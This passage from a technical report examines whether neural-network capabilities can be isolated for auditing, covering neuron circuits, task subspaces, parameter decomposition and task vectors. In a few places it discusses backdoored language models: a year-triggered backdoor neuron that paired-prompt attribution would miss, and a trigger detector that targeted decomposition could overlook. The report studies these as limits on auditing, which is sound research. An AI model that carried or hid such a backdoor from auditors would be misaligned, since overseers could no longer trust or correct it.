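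Few neurons recur, possibly because each takes part in several features, so Li and Subramani repeated the analysis with features in Gemma 2 2B. They used sparse autoencoders, separately trained networks that rewrite a layer's activity as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. The feature circuits were about a tenth the size of the neuron circuits and about as specific, with a gap of 28.3% of the original accuracy against 29.7% for neurons. Average reuse rose only from 9.4% to 17.3%, mostly because of addition, and a dictionary four times larger did not raise it further.

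In the missing-name task, removing the 256 features that recurred across its examples left accuracy at 100%, but removing each example's own top features cut the probability of the right name by a factor of more than 100,000. Li and Subramani conclude that the recurring features represent the sentence template, while the features that select the name change from example to example.

### Four domains in larger models

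Han and colleagues tested six larger models, of 24 to 123 billion parameters, on 46 tasks. They sorted the tasks into four broader domains that neuroscientists associate with different networks in the brain. These were formal reasoning (arithmetic, logic and code), language (grammar and word meanings), physical reasoning (such as whether an object floats), and social reasoning (beliefs, emotions and norms). For each task, they added up each neuron's scores over all examples and kept the top 0.1%, or roughly 1,300 to 2,500 neurons.

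Two tasks from the same domain had an average overlap of 12.9%, compared with 3.0% for two tasks from different domains. When the researchers grouped the tasks by overlap alone, the groups largely matched the four domains. To test causation, they ran a model on one task while disrupting the neurons they had found for another. They disrupted each neuron by setting its activity to what it would have been on the alternative version of the prompt. Accuracy fell by an average of 25.9 points when the two tasks came from the same domain and 2.5 points when they came from different domains.

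| Domain | Tasks | Overlap within the domain | Overlap with other domains | Drop within the domain | Drop its neurons cause elsewhere | Drop other domains' neurons cause here |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formal reasoning | 20 | 14.2% | 3.1% | 32.0 points | 3.0 points | 1.9 points |
| Language | 8 | 9.9% | 1.0% | 20.4 points | 0.5 points | 0.4 points |
| Physical reasoning | 9 | 12.7% | 4.7% | 16.0 points | 4.1 points | 4.2 points |
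| Social reasoning | 9 | 8.6% | 3.0% | 7.9 points | 2.0 points | 3.7 points |

Language comes closest to a double dissociation from everything else. The results for social reasoning point the same way, but the differences in accuracy drops there were not statistically significant. Han and colleagues also zeroed neurons while a 32-billion-parameter model explained how heat changes a rubber band. The model got the physics right but made grammatical errors when they zeroed its language neurons, and it wrote grammatical sentences with the wrong physics when they zeroed its physical-reasoning neurons.

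The headline average depends heavily on formal reasoning, which accounts for about two-thirds of the same-domain pairs. If the four domains were weighted equally, the drop within a domain would be about 19 points. Some of the formal tasks are also close variants, such as the same kind of sum written in digits and in words, so one would expect them to share neurons.

An index of 12.9% means that two sets of equal size share about 23% of their neurons, so even tasks in the same domain mostly have different top neurons. An index of 3.0%, for tasks in different domains, means that they share about 6%. Two random sets of this size would have an index of only about 0.05%, so tasks in different domains still share far more top neurons than they would by chance.

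Tasks in one domain tend to use similar words, so the overlap might reflect vocabulary instead of reasoning. Han and colleagues tested this by running the same analysis on GPT-2 small. The model was good at the language tasks, but on the reasoning tasks it mostly gave the same answer to both prompts in a pair. Its overlaps separated language from reasoning, but not the three kinds of reasoning from each other. The researchers infer that the finer divisions appear only when a model can do the tasks. That is plausible, but GPT-2 small is also hundreds of times smaller than the models in the main study, so other effects of size could explain the difference.

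A more direct check compared the neuron overlaps with several measures of similarity between the prompts. None of these measures recovered the four domains as well as the neurons did. Prompts from the same domain still had greater neuron overlap after the researchers accounted for prompt similarity, though the effect was much weaker with the measure based on the meaning of whole sentences. Similar wording probably explains only part of the pattern.

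### How far the two studies agree

Han and colleagues describe language models as modular, while Li and Subramani warn against treating a circuit as a separate part. Much of this apparent conflict comes from the size of the units studied. Each MLP block in Gemma 2 2B contains 9,216 neurons. If addition depends on some of them and the missing-name task on others, removing the block harms both tasks, even though they use different neurons. Han and colleagues found this arrangement in their larger models, where the neurons for all four domains were concentrated in the same middle and late layers. Li and Subramani also found, when they looked at neurons, that most tasks depended much more on their own set than on another task's.

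The studies also kept different shares of the network. Li and Subramani kept 10% for each example, but far fewer neurons remained after they discarded those that didn't recur. In Gemma 2 2B, the average task circuit had 2,242 neurons, about 0.9% of the total, which is still nine times the share that Han and colleagues kept.

The share of neurons selected matters because the strongest neurons are the most specific. As Han and colleagues widened their selection from 0.05% to 5% of neurons, the ratio of within-domain to cross-domain overlap fell from 5.4 to 1.4. Larger sets overlap more by chance, but the effects on accuracy also became less specific. In Qwen2.5-32B, disrupting the top 0.1% of neurons lowered accuracy by 18 points within a domain and 2 points across domains, while disrupting the top 5% lowered it by 43 and 17 points. Some of the extra damage may come from disrupting more neurons,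 whichever ones they are. But the smaller set clearly left out neurons that can change the answers, so an auditor who selects only the most specific neurons separates the domains more cleanly but gets a less complete subnetwork.

A domain is also much broader than the capabilities an auditor is likely to ask about. Han and colleagues never compared a task's own neurons with those of another task in its domain, so we can't tell from their accuracy figures whether addition depends more on its own neurons than on multiplication's. They did find that formal-reasoning tasks depend heavily on one another's neurons, and that arithmetic and code share more neurons than tasks from different domains do. This makes it harder to audit a model's coding ability without examining its arithmetic. Li and Subramani's results are more encouraging, because the neuron circuits for addition and Boolean logic hardly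 overlapped, even though both tasks would count as formal reasoning.

Neither study shows whether the neurons for one task recur across examples in a large model. Han and colleagues added up the scores before ranking the neurons, which hides any variation between examples. Li and Subramani think a larger model might have room for circuits that are both consistent and specific, but they tested no model above four billion parameters. Across Han and colleagues' six models, separation between domains showed no clear trend with size. The ratio of within-domain to cross-domain overlap was 3.5 in both the 24-billion-parameter model and a 70-billion-parameter model, and 4.3 in the largest.

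More training doesn't necessarily make circuits more consistent either. Li and Subramani followed OLMo-2-1B, a model with about a billion parameters, through its training. The same heads and blocks recurred most reliably across examples during the first 32 billion tokens. After that, they mostly recurred less reliably.

### What paired inputs leave out

Both studies chose their neurons by comparing paired inputs, and attribution patching gives a score of zero to any neuron that is equally active on both. One of Han and colleagues' pairs is 86 + 15 and 86 + 16. For this pair, the method picks out neurons that carry the difference between 15 and 16 through to the answer. A neuron that responds to the plus sign, or one that prepares the model to answer with a number, may be equally active on both inputs and so score zero, even though the model might be unable to add without it.

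A search based on pairs of questions about capitals would probably miss Yavuz's neurons for capital cities. The model needed the signal from these neurons, but it was nearly constant, so it should cancel out between the two questions and leave the neurons with scores close to zero. Machinery that serves every task, such as whatever makes the model follow an instruction, is especially likely to cancel out in this way. If it does, the neurons that remain will make different domains look more separate than they are.

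Han and colleagues also measured scores only at the last token before the answer, so the scores don't include what a neuron contributes at earlier tokens, for instance by processing one of the numbers.

Their main way of disrupting neurons has a related problem. Activity from the alternative prompt doesn't merely remove information, because it also pushes the model towards the wrong answer. The researchers therefore repeated the experiment in Qwen2.5-32B with average activity and with zeros. These are the accuracy drops within each domain:

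| Domain | Activity from the alternative prompt | Average activity | Zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formal reasoning | 32.9 points | 8.0 points | 6.2 points |
| Language | 19.6 points | 6.2 points | 8.5 points |
| Physical reasoning | 14.9 points | 1.8 points | 3.7 points |
| Social reasoning | 5.6 points | 1.9 points | 1.5 points |

When the neurons' activations were replaced with averages or zeros, the drops across domains were never more than 1.3 points, so the domains still looked separate. But the neurons look much less necessary than they did at first. Removing the top neurons of another physical-reasoning task, for example, lowered the model's score by less than four points on average. Either other neurons can take over, or most of the computation happens elsewhere.

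Li and Subramani first replaced activity with zeros, then repeated their tests using average activity from the alternative inputs and reached the same conclusions. For heads and blocks, the specificity gap grew from 0.7 to 1.6 points with EAP-IG and from 5.4 to 6.9 with RelP. For neurons, it grew from 29.4 to 36.1 with EAP-IG and from 26.8 to 30.7 with RelP.

All of these checks concern units that attribution patching had already selected, so they can't show which units it missed. Finding those would require removing neurons with scores near zero and measuring whether performance on the task drops.

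The choice of pairs therefore limits what an auditor can find. In the model with the 2024 backdoor, a neuron that detects the year scores zero if both prompts in every pair say 2023. A pair that differed only in the year would expose the neuron, but an auditor would be unlikely to build that pair without already suspecting the year.

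## Task subspaces and parameter components

Two functions can share every neuron in a layer and still be separable. Suppose a layer has to pass on two numbers, a and b, and carries them in two neurons:

n₁ = (a + b)/√2

n₂ = (a − b)/√2

Later layers recover a as (n₁ + n₂)/√2 and b as (n₁ − n₂)/√2. If a is 3 and b is 1, n₁ is about 2.83 and n₂ is about 1.41. Setting the first neuron to zero makes the later layers recover 1 for a and −1 for b, and setting only the second to zero makes them recover 2 for both. Removing either neuron corrupts both numbers, so testing neurons one at a time would suggest that the two functions can't be separated.

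Rotating the axes by 45 degrees separates a and b exactly. The new coordinates are (n₁ − n₂)/√2, which equals b, and (n₁ + n₂)/√2, which equals a. To remove a, the researcher converts the activity to these coordinates, sets the second one to zero and converts back. The neurons then hold 0.71 and −0.71, so later layers get 0 for a and the correct value of 1 for b.

A rotation preserves angles, so it can give two functions separate axes only if the network represents them in orthogonal directions. If two neurons compute n₁ = a + b and n₂ = b, no rotation puts a and b on separate axes. Subtracting n₂ from n₁ does, but that operation skews the space.

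### Learning a map that separates two tasks

Saha and colleagues test for each of these possibilities. They take the activity h at one layer, multiply it by a matrix Q, and divide the result into three blocks:

Qh = [z_A, z_B, z_rest]

The first block should carry function A, the second function B, and the third everything else. If Q is a permutation, it only reorders the neurons, so it can separate the two functions only when they use different neurons. An orthogonal map can also rotate the axes. A general linear map can stretch and skew the space too, but it must be invertible, and its condition number (the largest stretch divided by the smallest) must stay within a limit.

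For networks with well-defined tasks, Saha and colleagues train Q together with two linear readouts. One readout must produce the answers to task A from z_A alone, and the other the answers to task B from z_B alone. They then discard the readouts and run the original network on new trials. At every time step, they apply Q, set one block to zero, undo Q and let the network continue.

They score the result with a double dissociation index:

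DDI = smaller drop on a block's own task − larger drop on the other task

Any negative result counts as zero. In the invented Network 1 from the start of this report, removing each part in turn lowered scores by 50 and 45 points on the part's own task and by 4 and 3 points on the other task, so the index is 0.45 − 0.04 = 0.41. In Network 2, every drop was 50 points, so the index is zero.

### Recurrent networks that perform many tasks

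The best evidence for separable subspaces comes from small recurrent networks, which process their input one time step at a time and feed their activity back into themselves. In 2019, Yang, Joglekar and colleagues trained such networks on many short tasks borrowed from neuroscience. For each neuron, they compared how much its activity varied across trials of two tasks:

(variance in A − variance in B) / (variance in A + variance in B)

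A value of 1 means the neuron varies only in task A, and −1 means it varies only in task B. As Saha and colleagues recount, the neurons formed specialised groups when their activity followed the softplus function, which is never negative, but not when it followed tanh, which levels off at −1 and 1. Yang and colleagues took this to mean that the tanh networks lacked modular structure. In 2024, Driscoll, Shenoy and Sussillo, who studied how such networks reuse patterns of activity across tasks, suggested that the tanh networks did have modular structure, but that it didn't correspond to individual neurons.

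Saha and colleagues tested this suggestion on networks of 256 neurons, each trained on 11 tasks. They chose two tasks that should have no computation in common. In one, the network has to respond in the direction opposite to a stimulus, and in the other it has to report which of two stimuli is stronger. By the variance measure, 74% of the neurons in the softplus networks specialised in one of these tasks, compared with 30% in the tanh networks. These are the double dissociation indices:

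| How the researchers divided the activity | Softplus networks | Tanh networks |
|---|---|---|
| By neuron, using the variance measure | 0.59 | 0.00 |
| After a rotation | 0.73 | 0.37 |
| After a general linear map | 0.70 | 0.47 |

A search for a better assignment of neurons raised the tanh score only to 0.08. So, at least for these two tasks, a test on neurons would have missed a real separation.

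The method did not separate tasks that share a computation. One such pair was the comparison task and a version that also requires memory because a delay separates the two stimuli. Even with the most favourable settings, the index was 0.05 in the softplus networks and zero in the tanh networks. The results were about the same when the second task added a cue indicating which stimuli to ignore. Coding and arithmetic are probably more like these pairs than the first pair, since Han and colleagues found that coding and arithmetic share neurons.

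A second experiment used ten tanh networks that saw moving coloured dots, represented as two noisy numbers, and had to report either the motion or the colour depending on a cue. Here even rotations failed, and only general linear maps separated the two functions:

| Part removed | Accuracy on motion | Accuracy on colour |
|---|---|---|
| None | 87% | 87% |
| Motion subspace | 51% | 84% |
| Colour subspace | 85% | 56% |
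| Everything else | 72% | 72% |

Guessing would give 50% accuracy, so removing the motion subspace eliminated nearly all of the network's ability to judge motion. But removing the remaining activity, which belongs to neither subspace, lowered accuracy on both tasks by about 15 points. An auditor who inspected only the motion subspace would miss this other activity that motion judgements depend on.

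Saha and colleagues also found the single direction that best predicted the strength of the motion signal. This direction accounted for 77% of the signal's variance, yet removing it changed accuracy by less than half a percentage point. A researcher may be able to read information from a direction that the network doesn't need for its decision.

### Whether the map finds the separation or creates it

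A trained mask can give a random network an ability it never learned, so a trained map might also create a separation that wasn't in the network. Saha and colleagues tested for this in the motion and colour networks. The learned maps averaged an index of 0.26, compared with 0.0009 for random maps with the same amounts of stretching and 0.01 for maps trained on shuffled answers.

They ran similar checks on an image model. Maps trained with shuffled labels separated nothing. A map also failed to separate an image's exact content from its general category, as expected, because the content determines the category.

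These controls make it unlikely that the separation is an artefact of a flexible map. The test on the recurrent networks is also stronger than running a masked subnetwork alone, because the original network must do the task with its own weights after losing one subspace. But the training procedure somewhat favours the more flexible maps. It starts the rotations from the division by neurons and the general maps from the rotations, then keeps whichever version scores best on a rough estimate of the index. This could explain some of the improvement from one kind of map to the next, but hardly a rise from 0.00 to 0.37.

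The researchers also choose the two functions in advance. A high index shows that a network can lose one function and keep the other, but not that the network consists of those two parts or that removing one would spare an untested third task. The map for a different pair of tasks might divide the same activity quite differently.

### Images and sentences

For pretrained image and language models, Saha and colleagues used a different training signal. They collected examples that share one property and differ in another, such as one scene painted in two styles or two scenes in the same style. They trained Q to place images with the same content close together in one block and images with the same style close together in the other.

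To test the result, they took 10,000 new images made from 100 scenes in 100 styles. For each image, they found its 99 nearest neighbours in each block and counted how many shared its style. In Swin-Base, an image transformer, the style block gave 1.1 times as many style matches as the content block when Q could only reorder neurons. The ratio rose to 7.2 with a rotation and 16.1 with a general linear map. For content matches, the corresponding ratios were 1.0, 2.6 and 5.3. Most of the other image models showed the same pattern, but style separated poorly in the ResNet family.

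The language test compared grammar with meaning. Each sentence had paraphrases, which kept its meaning, and counterparts with the same grammatical template but different words. Saha and colleagues measured how much more accurately each block found its own kind of match than the other block did, then divided that difference by the block's own accuracy. In Pythia 410M, a small language model, the grammar block's advantage on the single nearest match was 0.33 after reordering neurons, 0.85 after a rotation and 0.94 after a general map. The meaning block's advantage was 0.16, 0.67 and 0.66, respectively. The researchers point out that paraphrases often repeat words, so some of the meaning block's advantage may reflect vocabulary.

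These results come entirely from retrieval tests, which show that a researcher can read grammar and meaning from different subspaces, but not that the model uses those subspaces separately. In Saha and colleagues' own experiment with the motion signal, a direction that carried the information turned out to be dispensable. They never removed the grammar subspace from a working language model to see whether the model made grammatical errors while still getting the facts right. Han and colleagues' experiments with neurons remain better evidence that a language model can lose one ability and keep another.

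### Splitting the weights into components

A subspace describes the activity at one layer, and Saha and colleagues have to name two functions before they can look for a subspace. Parameter decomposition starts from the weights and doesn't require a list of tasks. The goal is to express a network's weights as a sum of parameter components, each meant to implement one mechanism, with only a few needed for any given input.

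The two-neuron example shows how this can work where a mask over individual weights can't. Suppose the next layer has to double a and triple b, and pass them on in the same mixed form. Its weight matrix, row by row, is

W = [2.5, −0.5 ; −0.5, 2.5]

Each of the four weights affects both functions. But W is also the sum of two simpler matrices:

[1, 1 ; 1, 1] + [1.5, −1.5 ; −1.5, 1.5]

The first matrix doubles a and ignores b, and the second triples b and ignores a. Both are rank-one matrices, meaning that each responds to a single input direction and writes to a single output direction. When b is zero, the second matrix contributes nothing, so a researcher can delete it. Splitting W into its two rows is one of infinitely many alternatives, but an input that contained only a would then need both pieces. The preference for using few pieces on each input picks out the useful split.

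According to Apollo Research's *All Science Papers*, the earliest version of the method, attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD), looked for components that gave the shortest description of what influences the output on each input. Each component was as large as the whole network, which required a lot of memory, and researchers had to guess how many components an input would need. In *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025) replaced these components with rank-one pieces, tested them by removing random amounts of each, and recovered the known mechanisms of several toy networks.

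Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, then decomposed a small language model with a method called adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD). It writes each weight matrix as

W = Σ U_c V_cᵀ + Δ

Piece c reads from the direction V_c and writes to the direction U_c. The remainder Δ makes the sum exact, and a penalty keeps it small. There can be more pieces than the matrix has rows or columns, which allows for mechanisms in superposition.

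A separate network estimates the causal importance g of each piece at each token, on a scale from 0 to 1. If g is 1, the piece has to stay. If g is 0, the researchers should be able to remove any amount of it without changing the output. They multiply each piece by

m = g + (1 − g) · r

where r can be any number from 0 to 1. The output should stay nearly the same for every combination of values of r across all the pieces. Nobody can test every combination, so the training uses random ones together with adversarial ones, which an optimiser chooses to make the output as wrong as possible. A further penalty pushes the values of g towards zero. Another discourages pieces that matter on very many inputs, because such a piece may combine two unrelated mechanisms.

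The model had four layers and 67 million parameters. Its 24 decomposed matrices yielded about 10,000 active pieces, of which the model needed an average of 205 at each token. Many pieces had recognisable roles, such as responding to unclosed brackets. Pieces in the attention layers typically spanned several heads. For instance, one pair directed attention to recent tokens in several heads at once, so an analysis that treated heads as the basic parts would have split this mechanism up.

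The number of pieces also seems to depend more on the model than on the researchers' settings. In a separate set of runs, they varied the number of available slots from half to four times the original, and the method always used between 6,500 and 7,000. The pieces themselves were less stable, since the directions found in two runs from different random starting points had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.5, where 1 means identical directions and 0 means unrelated ones.

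### Why the pieces must be removable in any combination

An easier requirement would be that removing all the unimportant components together leaves the output unchanged. Bushnaq and colleagues use a hypothetical decomposition to show how this requirement can go wrong. For each training input x, the decomposition has a component that reproduces the network's output on x and is labelled important only on x. One last component, labelled unimportant on every input, makes the components sum to the original weights.

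This decomposition passes the easier test perfectly, because removing every component counted as unimportant on x leaves the component for x, which gives the right output. But the components amount to a lookup table that anyone could build without examining the network's weights. They fail the stricter test because leaving in the component for another input y, which should make no difference on x, would disrupt the output.

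The stricter test also counts components as important when they cancel each other out. If one raises an output and another lowers it by the same amount, removing both leaves the output unchanged, but removing only one changes it.

If a decomposition does pass, explanations of single inputs can be combined. Suppose S₁ is the set of pieces that matter on input x₁, and S₂ is the set that matters on x₂. Running the network with both sets should give

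f(x₁ | S₁ ∪ S₂) ≈ f(x₁ | S₁)

f(x₂ | S₁ ∪ S₂) ≈ f(x₂ | S₂)

On x₁, the rule allows researchers to keep or remove the extra pieces from S₂ freely, so keeping them can't change the answer. The same argument applies to x₂. Researchers could therefore start with single prompts, build up to a whole behaviour such as closing brackets, and eventually explain the entire network. A separate audit needs this additivity, which Mondorf and colleagues' string-editing circuits lacked.

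### Six pieces or 150

Bushnaq and colleagues tried both tests on the sentence "The princess lost her crown". They looked for the smallest set of pieces that still predicted "her" after "lost" with everything else removed, and found six. These formed two pathways, one carrying the information that a princess is female and the other that a pronoun often follows the verb. The six pieces gave "her" a probability of 0.895, compared with 0.586 for the full model.

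But when an adversary could restore any amount of the other pieces, the probability fell below 0.0005. A search that took the adversary into account kept 150 pieces, and with these the probability fell only to 0.443. According to Bushnaq and colleagues, the six pieces are enough to promote "her" but don't suppress pathways that favour other words. They think the same problem affects much of the earlier research on subnetworks, which seldom tested for it.

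Similar sentences used many of the same pieces. For "The prince lost his crown", the search that allowed for an adversary kept 160 pieces, including 95 of the 150 from the princess sentence at the same positions. With only the six pieces that the simpler search kept for the prince sentence, the model predicted "his" for the princess too, which suggests that it predicts "his" unless something indicates a woman.

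### How far the decomposition holds up

The method's main promise depends on the decomposition withstanding adversarial removal of its pieces, which it does only partly. Bushnaq and colleagues used an optimiser to search for supposedly unimportant pieces that would be harmful to remove together, then measured the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the resulting output and the original. The divergence is zero when the two sets of probabilities are identical.

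| Steps of adversarial search | Divergence from the original output |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.3 |
| 320 | 40.2 |

A longer search thus finds combinations that completely change what the model predicts, although the importance scores imply that none of them should matter.

Bushnaq and colleagues argue that a decomposition should not have to withstand every possible removal. A network in superposition may contain many inactive circuits that each add a little noise, which normally cancels out. An adversary could remove every circuit whose noise is negative, and the remaining positive noise would swamp the signal. They suggest requiring only that the decomposition survive the removals someone would realistically perform.

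That is a sensible standard for editing a model. Combining two explanations is also much less adversarial than anything a 320-step search would find, so many combinations may work. But the researchers don't know how much resistance is enough for explanations to add up reliably, which an auditor relying on additivity would need to know.

Performance also fell somewhat in less demanding tests. The original model's average prediction error (cross-entropy) was 2.71. It rose to 2.84 when random amounts of the unimportant pieces were removed, and to 2.94 when all of them were removed. The original model had reached an error of 2.94 after about 12% of its training, so the pieces the method labels important leave out a meaningful part of what the model learned.

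In a discussion of *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* on the forum LessWrong, one commenter expected the paper's method to have trouble separating circuits in the same layer that are all in use at every position of every prompt. The commenter thought the problem would be much more manageable for circuits that aren't almost always in use.

Size is another obstacle, since the largest model in Han and colleagues' study has more than 1,800 times as many parameters as this one. Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026), in *Weights Read and Write Features*, applied a related method to larger models, including one with eight billion parameters, but decomposed only one weight matrix in each for their main comparison. Their method ties each piece to a feature in the network's activity and trains the pieces to reproduce that matrix's output instead of the whole model's.

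Cao and colleagues tested how coherent their pieces were by having a language model pick out the one example in five that didn't belong. For a matrix in Gemma 2 2B, the language model succeeded 62% of the time with their pieces and 20% of the time with VPD's, which is no better than guessing. But they left out the training against removal in arbitrary combinations because it had mixed or negative effects on their results. Their pieces are easier to interpret, but the argument for combining explanations doesn't apply to them.

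### Decomposing a model for one task

An auditor interested in a single capability might not need to decompose the whole network. In *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models*, Christensen and Smith (2025) applied the earlier, stochastic method to GPT-2 small using only two sentences, stating that Kobe Bryant plays basketball and that Tiger Woods plays golf, and found 96 active pieces. Suppressing one or two of these made the model much less likely to name the right sport for the corresponding athlete and had little effect on other facts.

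Vigouroux and Sharkey (2026), in *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks*, point out that a few sentences produce activity in only some of the possible directions, so narrow data alone doesn't determine what a component does in the others. The component may explain the chosen sentences perfectly but behave arbitrarily on the model's other inputs.

Their solution is to train on two streams of data. On the target data, the pieces have to reproduce the model's output almost alone. On general text, a large catch-all component, equal to the original weights minus the pieces, is always available. Anything never used on the target data goes into the catch-all, and training on general text makes the pieces less likely to interfere with other tasks. When Vigouroux and Sharkey tried the older approach on two lines of Python in a 12-layer model, removing any of the resulting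 pieces seriously disrupted the model's predictions on unrelated text. With the new approach, they could erase the model's completion of either line and leave its other predictions almost unchanged.

They also used the method to extract everything that Bushnaq and colleagues' four-layer model uses for CSS, the language that sets the appearance of web pages. This took about 7% as much computation as the full decomposition and produced 1,638 pieces. When run alone, those pieces diverged from the original model by about 0.6 on CSS and by at least 2 on every other language they tried.

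This comes closer to a separate audit than most of the neuron and circuit studies do. The 1,638 pieces are about a sixth of the number in the full decomposition. Because the method doesn't compare paired prompts, machinery that every CSS file needs won't cancel out, as it can in attribution patching. An auditor can also check which pieces matter in general text.

Vigouroux and Sharkey couldn't remove only the model's CSS ability by deleting all 1,638 parameter components it uses, because other tasks depend on many of the same components. They did find some very specific components, including one that responds to indentation in CSS but not in Python, and deleting such components damaged CSS while sparing other languages. An audit of the model's CSS ability would therefore need to cover a few specialised components and many general ones. Inspecting only the specialised components would be quicker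 but would miss much of what the model uses to write CSS.

As with circuits, the choice of data limits what the auditor can find. If the CSS files never contain a backdoor's trigger, the mechanism that detects the trigger can end up in the catch-all. Even when the data are complete, the pieces may capture only some of a set of redundant mechanisms. Vigouroux and Sharkey think this problem may be worse in a targeted decomposition than in a full one, because the catch-all can absorb the rest.

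## Task vectors as records of what fine-tuning added

Parameter decomposition has to search for the pieces of a network. Fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on a particular task, supplies one piece without a search. A researcher subtracts the weights before fine-tuning from the weights afterwards and gets the task vector, a list of how much each weight changed:

τₜ = θₜ − θ₀

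The task vector for task t is θₜ − θ₀, where θ₀ is the base model's weights and θₜ is its weights after fine-tuning on t. If a tiny network has the weights (0.5, 1.0, −0.2) and fine-tuning changes them to (0.5, 1.3, −0.1), its task vector is (0, 0.3, 0.1). When a developer has added a capability by fine-tuning, an auditor might hope to inspect only this vector.

### Adding and subtracting tasks

Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues introduced task vectors in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic* (2023). They built a model that could do several tasks by adding the tasks' vectors to one base model, and they made a model worse at a task by subtracting its vector:

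addition: θ₀ + α · (τ₁ + τ₂ + …)

subtraction: θ₀ − α · τₜ

The researcher chooses the constant α by trying several values on held-out data. All the vectors must come from the same base model, as the survey *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026) points out. Otherwise, weights at the same position in two models could have unrelated functions.

*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reviews the original results on adding task vectors together. Models made from two vectors kept 98.9% of the accuracy of separately fine-tuned models, and models made from all eight kept 91.2%. A single model trained on all eight tasks together kept 99.4%. These were image classifiers, so the figures may not carry over to language models.

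*Understanding and Enforcing Weight Disentanglement in Task Arithmetic* (Liu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) reports results of subtraction for CLIP, a model trained to match images with text. Subtracting a task's vector lowered accuracy on that task from 64.5% to 18.1%, averaged over eight tasks. Accuracy on ImageNet, a general test of image recognition, fell only from 77.4% to 74.4%. But the researchers set α to keep at least 95% of the ImageNet accuracy, and ImageNet was the only control task. The base model could also do the eight tasks fairly well before any fine-tuning, so subtracting the vectors disrupted abilities that fine-tuning hadn't created.

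### Task vectors in a model's activity

Researchers also use the term "task vector" for a pattern of activity that forms when a language model picks up a task from a few examples in its prompt, without any change to its weights. The examples might be pairs of words with opposite meanings. In 2023, Hendel, Geva and Globerson found that a model condenses the examples into such a pattern in its middle layers. When they copied the pattern into a run on a prompt with no examples, the model often still did the task. Todd, Li and colleagues built similar patterns, called function vectors, by summing the average outputs of a few attention heads.

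These experiments suggest that a model can represent the choice of task separately from its input. The function vector for opposites doesn't contain a list of opposites, so later layers still have to find the right word, and they may use the same components for many other tasks. An auditor who found the function vector would know how the model selects the task but not how it carries the task out.

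### When one vector leaves other tasks alone

In 2023, Ortiz-Jimenez, Favero and Frossard proposed that adding changes in weights works because of a property they called weight disentanglement, which means that each task vector changes behaviour only on its own task's inputs. For two tasks, the model's output f on an input x should satisfy

f(x; θ₀ + α₁τ₁ + α₂τ₂) = f(x; θ₀ + α₁τ₁) if x belongs to task 1

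f(x; θ₀ + α₁τ₁ + α₂τ₂) = f(x; θ₀ + α₂τ₂) if x belongs to task 2

f(x; θ₀ + α₁τ₁ + α₂τ₂) = f(x; θ₀) for any other input

whatever the values of α₁ and α₂. This is a form of additivity. If it held, an auditor could test each vector alone and rely on the results after a developer had combined them.

*Task Addition and Weight Disentanglement in Closed-Vocabulary Models* (Hazimeh, Favero and Frossard, 2024) measures departures from this ideal with the disentanglement error. For each of two tasks, it compares the model that has only that task's vector with the model that has both vectors, and counts the share of the task's inputs on which their answers differ. The error is the sum of the two shares. If adding the second vector changes 3% of the answers on task 1, and adding the first changes 5% of the answers on task 2, the error is 0.08. The error leaves out inputs that belong to neither task,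 so a low error doesn't show that the model's other behaviour stayed the same.

Hazimeh and colleagues found low errors near the base model's weights for image transformers pretrained in several different ways. Favero (2025), in *The Physics of Data and Tasks*, describes this kind of structure as modular, with distinct directions in a large pretrained model's weights corresponding to localised tasks. But the accuracies show how little some of the vectors contributed once the researchers had added eight of them together:

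| Pretraining | Base model with a trained readout | Separately fine-tuned models | Base model plus eight vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled images (ImageNet-21k) | 80.7% | 91.7% | 81.7% |
| DINO (unlabelled images) | 82.2% | 90.6% | 82.2% |
| MAE (filling in hidden parts of images) | 62.8% | 84.5% | 63.1% |
| CLIP (400 million images with captions) | 86.3% | 92.9% | 89.8% |

The first column comes from training only a final layer for each task. With DINO, the best value of α was zero. The error must also be zero there, because vectors multiplied by zero add nothing and can't interfere with anything. A low error close to the base model can therefore mean either that the vectors do separate things or that they barely do anything.

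### The condition for zero interference

For small changes in the weights, a network's output changes roughly in a straight line:

f(x; θ₀ + τ) ≈ f(x; θ₀) + τ · g(x)

The gradient g(x) lists how much the output on x would change for a small increase in each weight. The dot stands for the inner product, which multiplies matching entries and adds up the results. Now take an input x from task t. With both vectors added, the output is

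f(x; θ₀) + τₜ · g(x) + τⱼ · g(x)

With only task t's own vector, it is

f(x; θ₀) + τₜ · g(x)

The two outputs agree only if

τⱼ · g(x) = 0 for every input x of task t

Suppose a network has three weights and the gradient of its output on one of task t's inputs is (1, 0, 2). If task j's vector is (0, 3, 0), the inner product is 1×0 + 0×3 + 2×0 = 0. Fine-tuning on task j made a large change, but only to the second weight, which doesn't affect the output on this input. If the vector is (0, 3, 0.5), the inner product is 1. Both tasks use the third weight, so even a small change to it alters task t's output.

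The effects of shared weights can also cancel out. A vector of (−1, 3, 0.5) changes two weights that matter to task t, but its inner product with the gradient for one input is still −1 + 0 + 1 = 0. If another of task t's inputs has the gradient (1, 0, 1), the inner product is −0.5. An auditor who tested only the first input would wrongly conclude that the vector does not affect task t.

### Separate features and separate weights

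Liu and colleagues prove that, within the straight-line approximation, two tasks are disentangled if the base model uses completely different features for them. They treat each column of a weight matrix as extracting one feature, so the interference τⱼ · g(x) is a sum with one term for each column. If task t doesn't use a column's feature, the gradient for that column is zero on task t's inputs. If task j doesn't use it, fine-tuning on task j leaves the column unchanged, so that part of τⱼ is zero. When the two tasks share no features, at least one of these is true of every column, so every term is zero.

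They say this condition is idealised and rarely holds in practice, because different tasks often rely on the same features. Even so, they found that the columns of one CLIP model's weight matrices are mostly close to perpendicular, as their theory predicts for a model with specialised features. This is weak evidence for specialisation, because random directions in a high-dimensional space are also nearly perpendicular.

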